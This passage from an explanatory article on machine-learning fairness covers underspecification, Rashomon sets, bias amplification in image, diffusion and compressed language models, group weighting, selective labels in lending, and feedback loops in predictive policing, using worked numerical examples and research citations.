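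The 50% figure needs some care because it includes cases where only one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest. The ultrasound models also had only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, the researchers' statistical method couldn't distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 17%, so some of the "equally valid" models may have been worse than others. More accurate models also disagreed less, which suggests that better training data would remove part of the problem.

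Language models with similar overall bias scores can still differ widely on particular kinds of bias. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, trained with different random seeds. On a standard test of stereotypes, their overall scores lay within 3.94 percentage points of one another. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points, though part of that is probably noise, since the test has relatively few sentences on the subject. The version closest to neutral on this test wasn't the closest on another, so choosing a seed by its score on one test isn't a reliable way to reduce bias.

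Part of the published difference between two models may therefore come from their random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence than usual to claim that one model beats another.

Few outsiders could afford to retrain one of the largest chatbots 50 times, so tests of these chatbots usually compare different products. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven language models on 240 medical cases, first in tidy form and then in the way a real patient might tell them. On one of the tidy tasks, deciding which problem was most urgent, five of the seven got 39 of 40 cases right. When the researchers added irrelevant detail, the models' scores on an index of how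 completely and concisely they extracted the facts ranged from 0.64 to 4.98. When patients contradicted their own lab results, GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgments and DeepSeek 6%. When only the patient's demographic details changed, the models' consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.675 for a small model with extra medical training to 0.900 for DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro.

These models differ in their data and design, so the results don't isolate the effect of underspecification. But a hospital that chose among them by their scores on tidy cases would have little basis for its choice.

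Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on medical questions with their accompanying images and then without them. On questions from the journal JAMA, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 84.8% with images. Without them, o3's score fell by 2.1 points and Gemini's by 9.9. But on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, the scores of both models and GPT-5 fell by between 13 and 15 points.

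The researchers also picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% right, but GPT-5, o3 and Gemini all got about 37% without the image. Such similar scores suggest a shared shortcut more than underspecification. The models may have learned which diagnoses are common in such questions, or may have seen some of the answers during training. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the method would work on them too.

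### Equally accurate, unequally fair

Equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Researchers call a group of models with roughly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where such models give conflicting predictions, from fairness multiplicity, where they meet different standards of fairness or meet the same standard to different degrees.

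Suppose the bank tests two models on 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, of whom 80% in each group would repay a loan.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy majority applicants refused | 60 of 640 (9.4%) | 80 of 640 (12.5%) |
| Creditworthy minority applicants refused | 40 of 160 (25%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) |
| Applicants accepted who would default | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

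Both models make 150 mistakes, so a loss function that counts all mistakes equally scores them the same. Model B removes the gap between the groups without reducing accuracy, but it refuses at least 20 creditworthy majority applicants whom model A would have accepted.

The existence of equally good models matters in American law, where a practice that disproportionately hurts a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm, especially if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative nearly always exists. Unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, another model can make about as many mistakes on different people. A company is unlikely to have found the least discriminatory of these models by accident. Finding that one may be very hard,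 but the paper argues that with some effort the company can almost certainly find a model that discriminates less than its current one.

Lawyers and computer scientists also disagree about who should search for a less discriminatory model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that the burden should fall on the company, not on the person who sues it. That seems sensible, because the company has the data and can retrain the model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that developers who select models only for accuracy have little reason to expect them to be fair.

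The BERT experiment is good evidence that the choice exists, since models with almost the same accuracy differed widely in their gender associations. The kidney experiment is more mixed. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs and trained a new model, it scored 36.8 on the ordinary test, slightly above the 34.6 to 36.6 of the originals, so a good score didn't require the time of day. But the time of day could still be predicted from the new model's internal numbers with 85% accuracy, because other inputs carried the same information. Deleting a column therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stops relying on the information in it.

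It is less clear how much a search would help in practice. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that the case for a legal duty depends on how much of the disparity a search removes, compared with picking any equally accurate model without regard to fairness. Knowing that a fairer model exists doesn't establish how large that reduction would be.

A bank that searches many models for a fair one can also end up with a model that only looks fair by chance. A test set of 300 borrowers, like the bank's, would include about 15 from the minority, of whom about 12 repaid. Suppose the bank trains 50 models, each of which would wrongly refuse a quarter of creditworthy minority applicants in the long run. If the mistakes fall at random, the chance that a given model refuses none of those 12 is 0.75¹², or about 3%. One or two of the 50 will probably look perfectly fair by luck, and the bank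 will choose one of them. It would need to check its choice on fresh data with many more minority borrowers.

The search also leaves the target variable unchanged. A hospital that picked the fairest of many equally accurate cost models would still be predicting cost instead of need.

Some people object to the arbitrariness itself, whichever group it affects. A patient might resent a diagnosis that would have been different with another random seed. Lockfisch and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that isolated arbitrary decisions aren't necessarily wrong unless some other right is at stake. They think medicine is such a case, because patients are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence. In lending, some disagreement between models may even be useful. If every bank used the same model, the people it wrongly refused would be refused by every bank.

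### Does averaging help?

Training many models and averaging their predictions makes the outcome depend much less on any one seed, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Averaging the bank's models (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the cash-paid applicant 0.5. If having a job is what matters, the right answer is 1, and the average is worse than the first model alone.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in their 50 image-recognition models. Averaging the models improved accuracy on the ordinary test and usually helped somewhat on the stress tests, but on pixelated images the average of all 50 never beat the best single model. The researchers recommend choosing models that meet the requirements of a particular use and averaging only those. Someone has to know those requirements first, and a model that passes one stress test may well fail another, since results on different tests were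 often only weakly related.

Averaging is more useful for measurement. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the random seed changed how strongly language models showed human-like reasoning errors, but averages over three seeds revealed stable patterns. An auditor who wants to know what a training method tends to produce should therefore test models trained with several seeds.

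Comparing several models can also show when a prediction is unreliable. Lockfisch and colleagues put their models in groups of two, five or ten that gave an answer only when every model agreed, and left the other cases to a doctor. On most of the datasets, these groups agreed with one another more often than single models did, and a larger share of the answers they gave were correct. But for some chest X-rays, every model in the group gave the same wrong answer, so agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, as with the annotators who all misread the same dialect.

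Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to reduce disagreement among the models. They correct training examples that none of the good models can predict, use separate data to find and fix errors near a doubtful case, and adjust pairs of models that conflict there. In their experiments, disagreement fell while accuracy stayed competitive. The bank could then train one simple model to reproduce the reconciled predictions. But the method needs reliable labels near the doubtful case. The bank has never lent to anyone paid in cash, so it would have to lend to some of these applicants and see whether they repay.

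## What does the learning algorithm add of its own?

Training a model with a new random seed can make one applicant lose a loan and another get one, often for no reason. The loss function, the size of the model and the rule for turning probabilities into answers can instead push results in the same direction every time, even when the data and labels stay the same.

### One prediction for two groups

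Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients need to recover from an operation. The average is 10 days for 90% of patients and 20 days for the other 10%, but nothing in the records shows which kind a patient is. The model therefore has to predict the same number, c, for everybody. If the loss function squares each error, the part of the average loss that depends on c is

0.9 × (10 − c)² + 0.1 × (20 − c)²

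This is smallest at c = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, which is 1 day above the majority's average and 9 days below the minority's. The records are accurate and the sample has the right proportions, so adding more records of the same kind would still give a value close to 11.

The best prediction depends on the loss function. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, and patients within each group differed little, the best prediction would be about 10, and nearly all of the error would be in predictions for the minority group.

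This is a simple case of aggregation bias, in which one model covers groups that need different ones. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so the same reading can mean different things. A single model may then not be the best for any group, even if each group has the same number of patients in the data. In the hospital example, equal numbers of both kinds of patient would lead to a prediction of 15 days, which is 5 days off for each group.

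The direct remedy for aggregation bias is to record what distinguishes the groups and let the model use it. Suresh and Guttag also mention models that share some structure across groups and fit the rest separately for each group. Hiding group membership from the model, which many people consider fairer, does not reduce this bias.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when one model shared by two groups produces a larger gap in error between them than a separate model for each group would. This can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. The result depends on the size of the model and on regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. Stopping training early or tuning the penalty can reduce the gap, but some gaps remain however large the model gets.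 The theory covers only linear models, and the researchers acknowledge that other neural networks may behave differently.

### How 67% becomes 84%

Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions link a group to an outcome more strongly than the training data do. Suppose that 67% of the people pictured cooking are women, and that the pictures give no other clue to the cook's gender. A model that always answers "woman" is right 67% of the time. If it answered "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures, its answers would have the correct proportions, but it would be right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favors always answering "woman", which raises the share of cooks labeled as women from 67% to 100%.

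Most pictures contain clues to the cook's gender, which makes the effect smaller. If gender were obvious in half of the pictures and the model answered "woman" for the rest, it would label 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the cooks as women.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on pictures of 212 human activities to predict what was happening and who was doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions for new pictures. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training data but 12% in the predictions.

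Cooking and serving were unusually bad cases. The imbalance grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across the activities, though it grew for fewer than half of them. In a second collection, where the model had to name objects such as forks and keyboards, the average increase was 3.6 points. In both collections, imbalances that were already large tended to grow the most.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's scores for all the test pictures together to bring the share of men in each activity within five points of the share in the training data. This reduced the average amplification for activities from 4.2 to 2.5 points on the final test pictures. Accuracy barely changed (24.14% before, 24.01% after) because the method first changes predictions that were nearly tied. But the method is designed only to restore the training data's proportions, so at best women would still be about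 67% of the cooks.

### When amplification occurs

The cooking example suggests that amplification depends on what a model can easily detect. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested this with artificial groups. The researchers sorted pictures of everyday objects into two classes and turned some into photographic negatives. In one experiment, negatives made up 20% of one class and 80% of the other. A network then predicted each picture's class, and the researchers measured whether its predictions linked negatives to a class more strongly than the labels did.

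There was no amplification when negatives were equally common in both classes. Amplification generally increased with the imbalance, until the imbalance was nearly total and had little room to grow. It was also much stronger early in training. Negatives are easy to recognize, so the network could reduce the loss fastest by relying on that feature, and it learned to recognize the objects only later. When the network instead had to predict whether a picture was a negative, early training weakened the link between negatives and class.

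They confirmed this by blending two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. Amplification appeared when the group's picture was more visible and disappeared when it was faint. This is worrying for photographs of people, since gender is often easier to recognize than, say, occupation.

Amplification also depended on network size and was lowest in medium-sized networks. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks can learn only the easy feature, while large ones can learn the objects and still use the easy feature to make their predictions more confident. The regularization setting with the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one with the highest accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will probably accept some avoidable amplification. The experiments used small networks and artificial groups, so the exact settings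 won't carry over to other systems.

### Programs that draw and write

Amplification is harder to measure in image generators. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, seems to considerably exaggerate the link between gender and occupation in its training data. But Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that training captions often state a person's gender, while testers' prompts usually don't. Once the researchers allowed for such differences between captions and prompts, most of the apparent amplification disappeared.

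The bias that remains can depend on settings that have nothing to do with training. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked one version of it for portraits of a lawyer and varied only the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps, while the share of women fell from about 5% to just over 1%. Picture quality stopped improving long before the share of men stopped rising.

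A larger effect appears in diffusion language models, which start with a page of blanks and fill in a few at a time, in any order. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied one called LLaDA. Before writing anything, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but only 21% of the managers in its finished stories were women.

The difference came from the sampler, the part of the program that selects which words to keep. At each step it draws a word for every blank but keeps only the words the model rates most probable. A less likely pronoun may be drawn and then discarded, which is enough to reduce its chance from 40% to 22%. The sampler also starts with the blanks where the model is most confident, and this produces text that leans toward men before the first pronoun appears. Since a woman was the likelier choice for the manager, the reversal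 probably began with that surrounding text. Filling more blanks at once saves time but strengthens the bias. In stories where the model's probabilities were nearly balanced, the share of men rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to choose the character's gender before writing anything else. This brought the split to within 1.4 points of even, and the stories became more fluent.

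Most chatbots don't have this problem at the standard setting, because they write one word at a time and draw each word exactly according to the model's probabilities. In the same study, when the ordinary language model Qwen was made more predictable by always choosing the most likely word, the share of women rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

### What a smaller model loses

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. Pruning removes some of the model's weights, and quantization stores them with less precision. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, a drop most developers would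 find acceptable.

The loss was uneven, as this table of approximate error rates shows.

| Error | Full model | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men labeled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Non-blond women labeled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the top two rows, where the error rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. But the men's rate started very low and rose only half a percentage point, and in the bottom two rows blond women lost more than blond men. So the rarest group doesn't lose most on every measure. The pictures on which the full and pruned networks usually disagreed are better evidence for their argument. Rare attributes were overrepresented among those pictures, and even the full networks were less accurate on them.

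Later work on language models complicates the idea that compression harms accuracy on rare cases first. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models with 11 methods and tested them on questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models were still most accurate on famous subjects, but on one of the two question sets they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. One possible reason is that some correct answers about obscure subjects had been lucky guesses, which compression wouldn't necessarily affect. The pattern was less consistent on the other question set.

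Average bias scores can also hide changes that cancel out. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, compression made a model's answers about men about 6 percentage points more stereotyped and its answers about women about 4 points less stereotyped, while the overall score hardly changed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same thing across 50 quantized models, with up to 21% of answers switching between biased and unbiased without a change in the average score. Answers that the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

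Heavier compression can shift answers toward stereotypes, not just reshuffle them. Language models commonly use 16 bits for each weight, and compression lowers that number. Emilio Ferrara (2026) found in *QuantiBias* that models rebutted stereotypes about as often at 4 bits per weight as before compression, but 25 to 54 percentage points less often at 2.8 bits or below. Some of those models mostly just repeated the prompt, but two others kept writing and endorsed stereotypes 17 and 20 points more often on one set of prompts. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers became stereotyped at 3 bits.

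The clearest losses are in languages other than English. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half of a model's weights lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. However, *UniComp* (2026) found no consistently larger loss for languages with little training data than for other non-English languages.

Part of this damage depends on the data used to decide what to prune. Developers often run sample text through the model and remove the parts that contribute least. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows that pruning with English samples removes parts the model needs for Lithuanian. Using equal amounts of English and Lithuanian text prevented most of the damage, with little loss of performance in English.

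### Is bias a data problem?

Researchers have argued about this in public. In June 2020, PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred faces, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's research on AI ethics, objected that one can't reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets. LeCun answered that he hadn't meant data were the only cause.

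Sara Hooker developed the objection in a 2021 essay, *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*. She argued that design choices such as compression affect which examples a model gets wrong, so they aren't neutral. Developers also can't realistically label every sensitive attribute and balance a dataset on all of them, so it's worth changing the model's design too.

Antonio Ferrara's 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, extends the argument to networks. A route planner with perfect maps can speed up traffic overall while depriving one neighborhood's shops of customers. Ferrara attributes such inequality to the combination of the network's shape and the program's objective, rather than to biased data alone.

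LeCun was right that data matter a great deal, and very probably right about Senegal. Hall and colleagues' networks had no bias to amplify when the data were balanced, and Seshadri and colleagues traced most of what looked like an effect of the algorithm to mismatched text. But a better dataset isn't always enough. The hospital's prediction stays wrong for both groups even when the groups are the same size, and LLaDA's sampler reversed the gender of most managers with no change to the data. Gebru's objection also went beyond data and algorithms, since people can do harm by building the wrong system or misusing a sound one.

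In some cases, a biased prediction can be attributed equally well to the data or to the loss function. If the hospital copied each minority record until it appeared nine times, the groups would be equally large and the best prediction would move from 11 to 15. If it left the data alone and multiplied each minority patient's loss by nine, the prediction would also be 15. Whether the original 11 is attributed to the data or to the loss function then depends mostly on which one somebody is willing to change.

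### Giving groups more weight

Multiplying losses in this way is called group weighting. A worst-group objective goes further and minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. If L₁ is the majority's average loss and L₂ the minority's, the three options are:

- ordinary training: minimize 0.9 × L₁ + 0.1 × L₂
- equal group weights: minimize 0.5 × L₁ + 0.5 × L₂
- worst-group training: minimize the larger of L₁ and L₂

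Now suppose that every majority patient recovers in exactly 10 days, while minority patients take 20 days on average, with a variance of 20. This variance adds 20 to the minority patients' average squared error, whatever the prediction.

| Method | Prediction | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 1 | 101 | 11 |
| Equal weights | 15 | 25 | 45 | 27 |
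| Worst-group | 16 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Separate predictions | 10 and 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Both alternatives make predictions much better for the minority but worse for the majority. The worst-group objective even moves past the midpoint, because minority patients are harder to predict, and it stops only when predictions are equally bad for both groups. Separate predictions are better for everyone, but they require the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the prediction. The other methods need that information only during training.

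When the inputs contain useful clues, a model can usually improve on the minority with less loss of accuracy elsewhere. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that worst-group training improved accuracy on the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The method worked only with stronger regularization than usual or when training was stopped early. Otherwise, a large network can fit every training example perfectly, so every group's training loss falls to almost zero and weighting the groups differently no longer makes a difference.

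Extra weight also magnifies errors in a small group's records. If the bank gave its 570 majority borrowers and 30 minority borrowers equal total weight, each minority borrower would count as much as 19 majority borrowers, and one wrongly recorded default in the minority group would count as 19. Extra weight can't correct biased labels either, such as the ratings in the hiring data.

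## What happens when a system's own decisions determine what it learns next?

Giving some records more weight can't help people who have no records, and a model in use often determines who has none. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if it releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases where someone made a particular decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

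### Refusals that nobody checks

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank for a loan, and its model accepts 8,000 of them.

| | Would repay | Would default | Outcomes the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Refused | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |

The model made 800 wrong approvals and 1,600 wrong refusals. The wrong approvals cost the bank money, but each one enters the next training set as a default, so the next model can learn from it. Refused applicants have no loan to repay or default on, so the bank has no data showing which refusals were wrong.

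Testing doesn't reveal them either. The model predicted repayment in all 8,000 recorded cases and was right in 90% of them. Among all 10,000 applicants, it was right for 7,200 of those it accepted and 400 of those it refused, or 76% overall. A larger test set of the same kind would only estimate the 90% more precisely. The bank can conclude from its own records only that the model's accuracy across all applicants lies between 72%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, and 92%, if none of them would have.

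D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved someone the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But there was no loan to check if the officer had refused someone the system would have approved. Such records are good for testing a stricter policy but of little use for testing a more generous one, which a lender needs to do if it wants to expand access to credit.

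Retraining can make a model's errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which every loan applicant would repay. There are two types of applicant, and the initial model refuses the type that makes up 90% of the total. All the accepted applicants repay, so the records contain no defaults. Retraining on these records pushes the model's only weight to its maximum, which makes the model as confident as possible that the refused type would default. If the records included everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and the model would treat both types alike.

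*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example. It simulates a new bank that knows applicants' credit scores but not how scores relate to repayment, and that makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank lends to everyone above a starting cutoff, learns from the results and then sets its permanent rule. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the permanent rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. More lenient starting rules could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

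Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that some lenders never correct a first cutoff that is too strict. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. The lender sees repayment only from people it lends to, so if everyone above the cutoff repays, it finds no errors and the cutoff stays where it is.

The proof doesn't cover every lender. A bank that has lent to people with scores down to 600 can make a reasonable guess about those with 590, and its next model may well accept them. But it can't make that guess about people who don't resemble anyone it has accepted, such as the applicants paid in cash.

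### Arrests as a measure of crime

In lending, new records come from people the model rated as likely to repay, while in fraud detection and policing they come from people or places it flagged as suspicious. Insurers typically investigate the claims ranked most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can mislead them about what fraud looks like.

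Police data have the same weakness, because an offense gets into the records only if somebody notices it:

recorded crimes = crimes committed × chance that a crime gets recorded

Arrests and other police records are therefore a proxy for crime, much as cost was a proxy for the need for care. The chance of recording a crime depends partly on where the police are, and a model that directs patrols can change it. This creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data on which it is later trained. (Language models that learn from text written by other models are in a similar cycle.)

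Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, apart from differences in population density. But drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

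The researchers then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It adapts a model of earthquakes and aftershocks. For each square on a map, the predicted rate of crime at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate, by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The police send extra patrols to the squares with the highest rates.

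For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have picked. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run had no feedback loop, because the algorithm used only real records. To simulate one, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included these extra crimes in the data for the following days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other squares grew well beyond its level in the original run.

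The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't establish how much more crime police really find where they are sent. It does show that the algorithm does not correct for the extra discoveries.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. Most drug use happens indoors, and about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Lum also pointed out that the feedback loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The racial comparison, however, does depend on those estimates.

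### Sixty balls and forty balls

Ensign and colleagues published a simpler model of the loop in 2018, based on drawing balls from an urn. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime. Because of heavier patrols in the past, the police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The urn contains one ball for each incident, and every day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the day's patrol to the district it stands for, and put the ball back.
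2. If the patrol discovers an incident, add another ball for that district.

Patrols follow the records, and the records follow the patrols. Since crime is equal, a patrol is equally likely to discover something in either district. The next discovery is therefore in A with probability 0.6, which brings A's share of the balls to 61/101, and in B with probability 0.4, which brings it to 60/101. On average, A's new share is

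(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 60.6 / 101 = 0.6

The same calculation works for any share, so the expected share stays at 60% forever, though the correct figure is 50%. In any one run, the share moves around and then settles. The final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, so it falls between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. If the police had started with 6 and 4 incidents, the range would be about 30% to 86%, so chance in the first few patrols could matter more than anything that happens later.

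Now suppose that A has 10% more crime, so that its true share is 52.4%. If A's share of the balls is s, its expected share of new discoveries is

1.1s / (1.1s + 1 − s)

This is larger than s whenever s is between 0 and 1. At s = 0.6 it is 62.3%, so the new records are skewed further toward A than the old ones were, and more patrols go there. A's share keeps rising until it reaches 100%. The table shows the typical path, without random fluctuations.

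| Crime in A | A's true share | A's share after 10,000 records | After 1,000,000 records | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in B | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% on average |
| 10% higher | 52% | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| Twice as high | 67% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |

When the difference in crime is small, the drift is very slow, because old records pile up and each new one counts for less. The drift is much faster if the software uses only recent records. If the police replaced the whole urn every month with that month's discoveries, the ratio of A's records to B's would typically grow by 10% a month. Starting at 1.5, it would pass 9 after 19 months, and over 90% of patrols would then go to a district with 52% of the crime.

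Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to discoveries in places where the police were more likely to be. The police add a discovery to the urn only with a probability equal to the other district's share. If A's share is 60% and B's is 40%, a discovery in A is added 40% of the time and one in B 60% of the time. With equal crime, the expected additions are proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 for B. These are equal, so A's share moves toward 50%. If A has 10% more crime, the expected additions are in the ratio 11 to 10 and its share moves toward 52.4%.

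This correction discards 52% of discoveries at the start. It also requires the police to choose patrols at random with known probabilities. A department that always visits only the top squares on a list has no discoveries from the other squares, and weighting can't make up for that.

### Reports from residents

The most important objection to the urn model is that victims report most burglaries, wherever the police are patrolling. Suppose the residents of each district report half as many incidents as a patrol stationed there every day would discover. If crime is equal, A's share of the records now returns to 50%. If A has 10% more crime, its share settles at about 55% instead of 100%, and if it has twice as much, at about 78%. Ensign and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it.

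This assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. Lum and Isaac note that willingness varies with trust in the police, so reports can be skewed too, although more patrols don't automatically increase that skew. The simple urn model is more accurate for drug possession, which has no victim to report it.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where three police divisions took part in a randomized trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on some days and a human analyst on others, in random order, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested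 didn't differ significantly, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Crime was higher there too, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). The algorithm used only reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so the extra arrests didn't go back into its data. If they had, as in the Oakland simulation, they could have started a feedback loop.

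The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, not with patrols that ignored crime records. If the analysts' maps were already skewed, an equally skewed algorithm would have produced no difference between the two. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated at random in the same places, so any effect that built up over months would have influenced both. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, though they acknowledge in their paper that pessimism may be warranted if such a system learns from arrests or from crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

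Motherboard's *Minority Retort: Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing* reports that Oakland's police turned the software down, so the feedback loop was never tested there. It also reports that nearby Richmond and Milpitas dropped PredPol. The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac's study didn't involve predictions that any police force had used. The Markup's analysis of PredPol's real predictions found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income neighborhoods. That is consistent with a feedback loop, but also with more reported crime in those neighborhoods.

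### Predictive policing by 2026

In a 2014 survey that Motherboard cites, 38% of police representatives said their departments already used predictive policing, and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years. It didn't become the standard tool they expected. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023.

Predictive policing has outlasted the company. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still counted it among the most debated police strategies. In September, 404 Media reported that units of the US Border Patrol analyze Americans' financial activity and other data and pass leads to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarizes the report. If the results of these stops go back into the system's data, they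 would create a feedback loop like the one for drug crime, because nearly all reports of what drivers have in their cars would come from the police.

*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes police departments that also increasingly use AI to draft reports and analyze evidence. This could also affect police records, even when no algorithm chooses where officers go.

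### Lending to people the model would refuse

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to accept some of them, which computer scientists call exploration. Suppose the bank in the first example lends to a random 10% of the 2,000 people its model refuses. About 160 of these 200 borrowers repay and 40 default. The bank can now estimate that 80% of the refused group would repay, give or take 5.5 percentage points.

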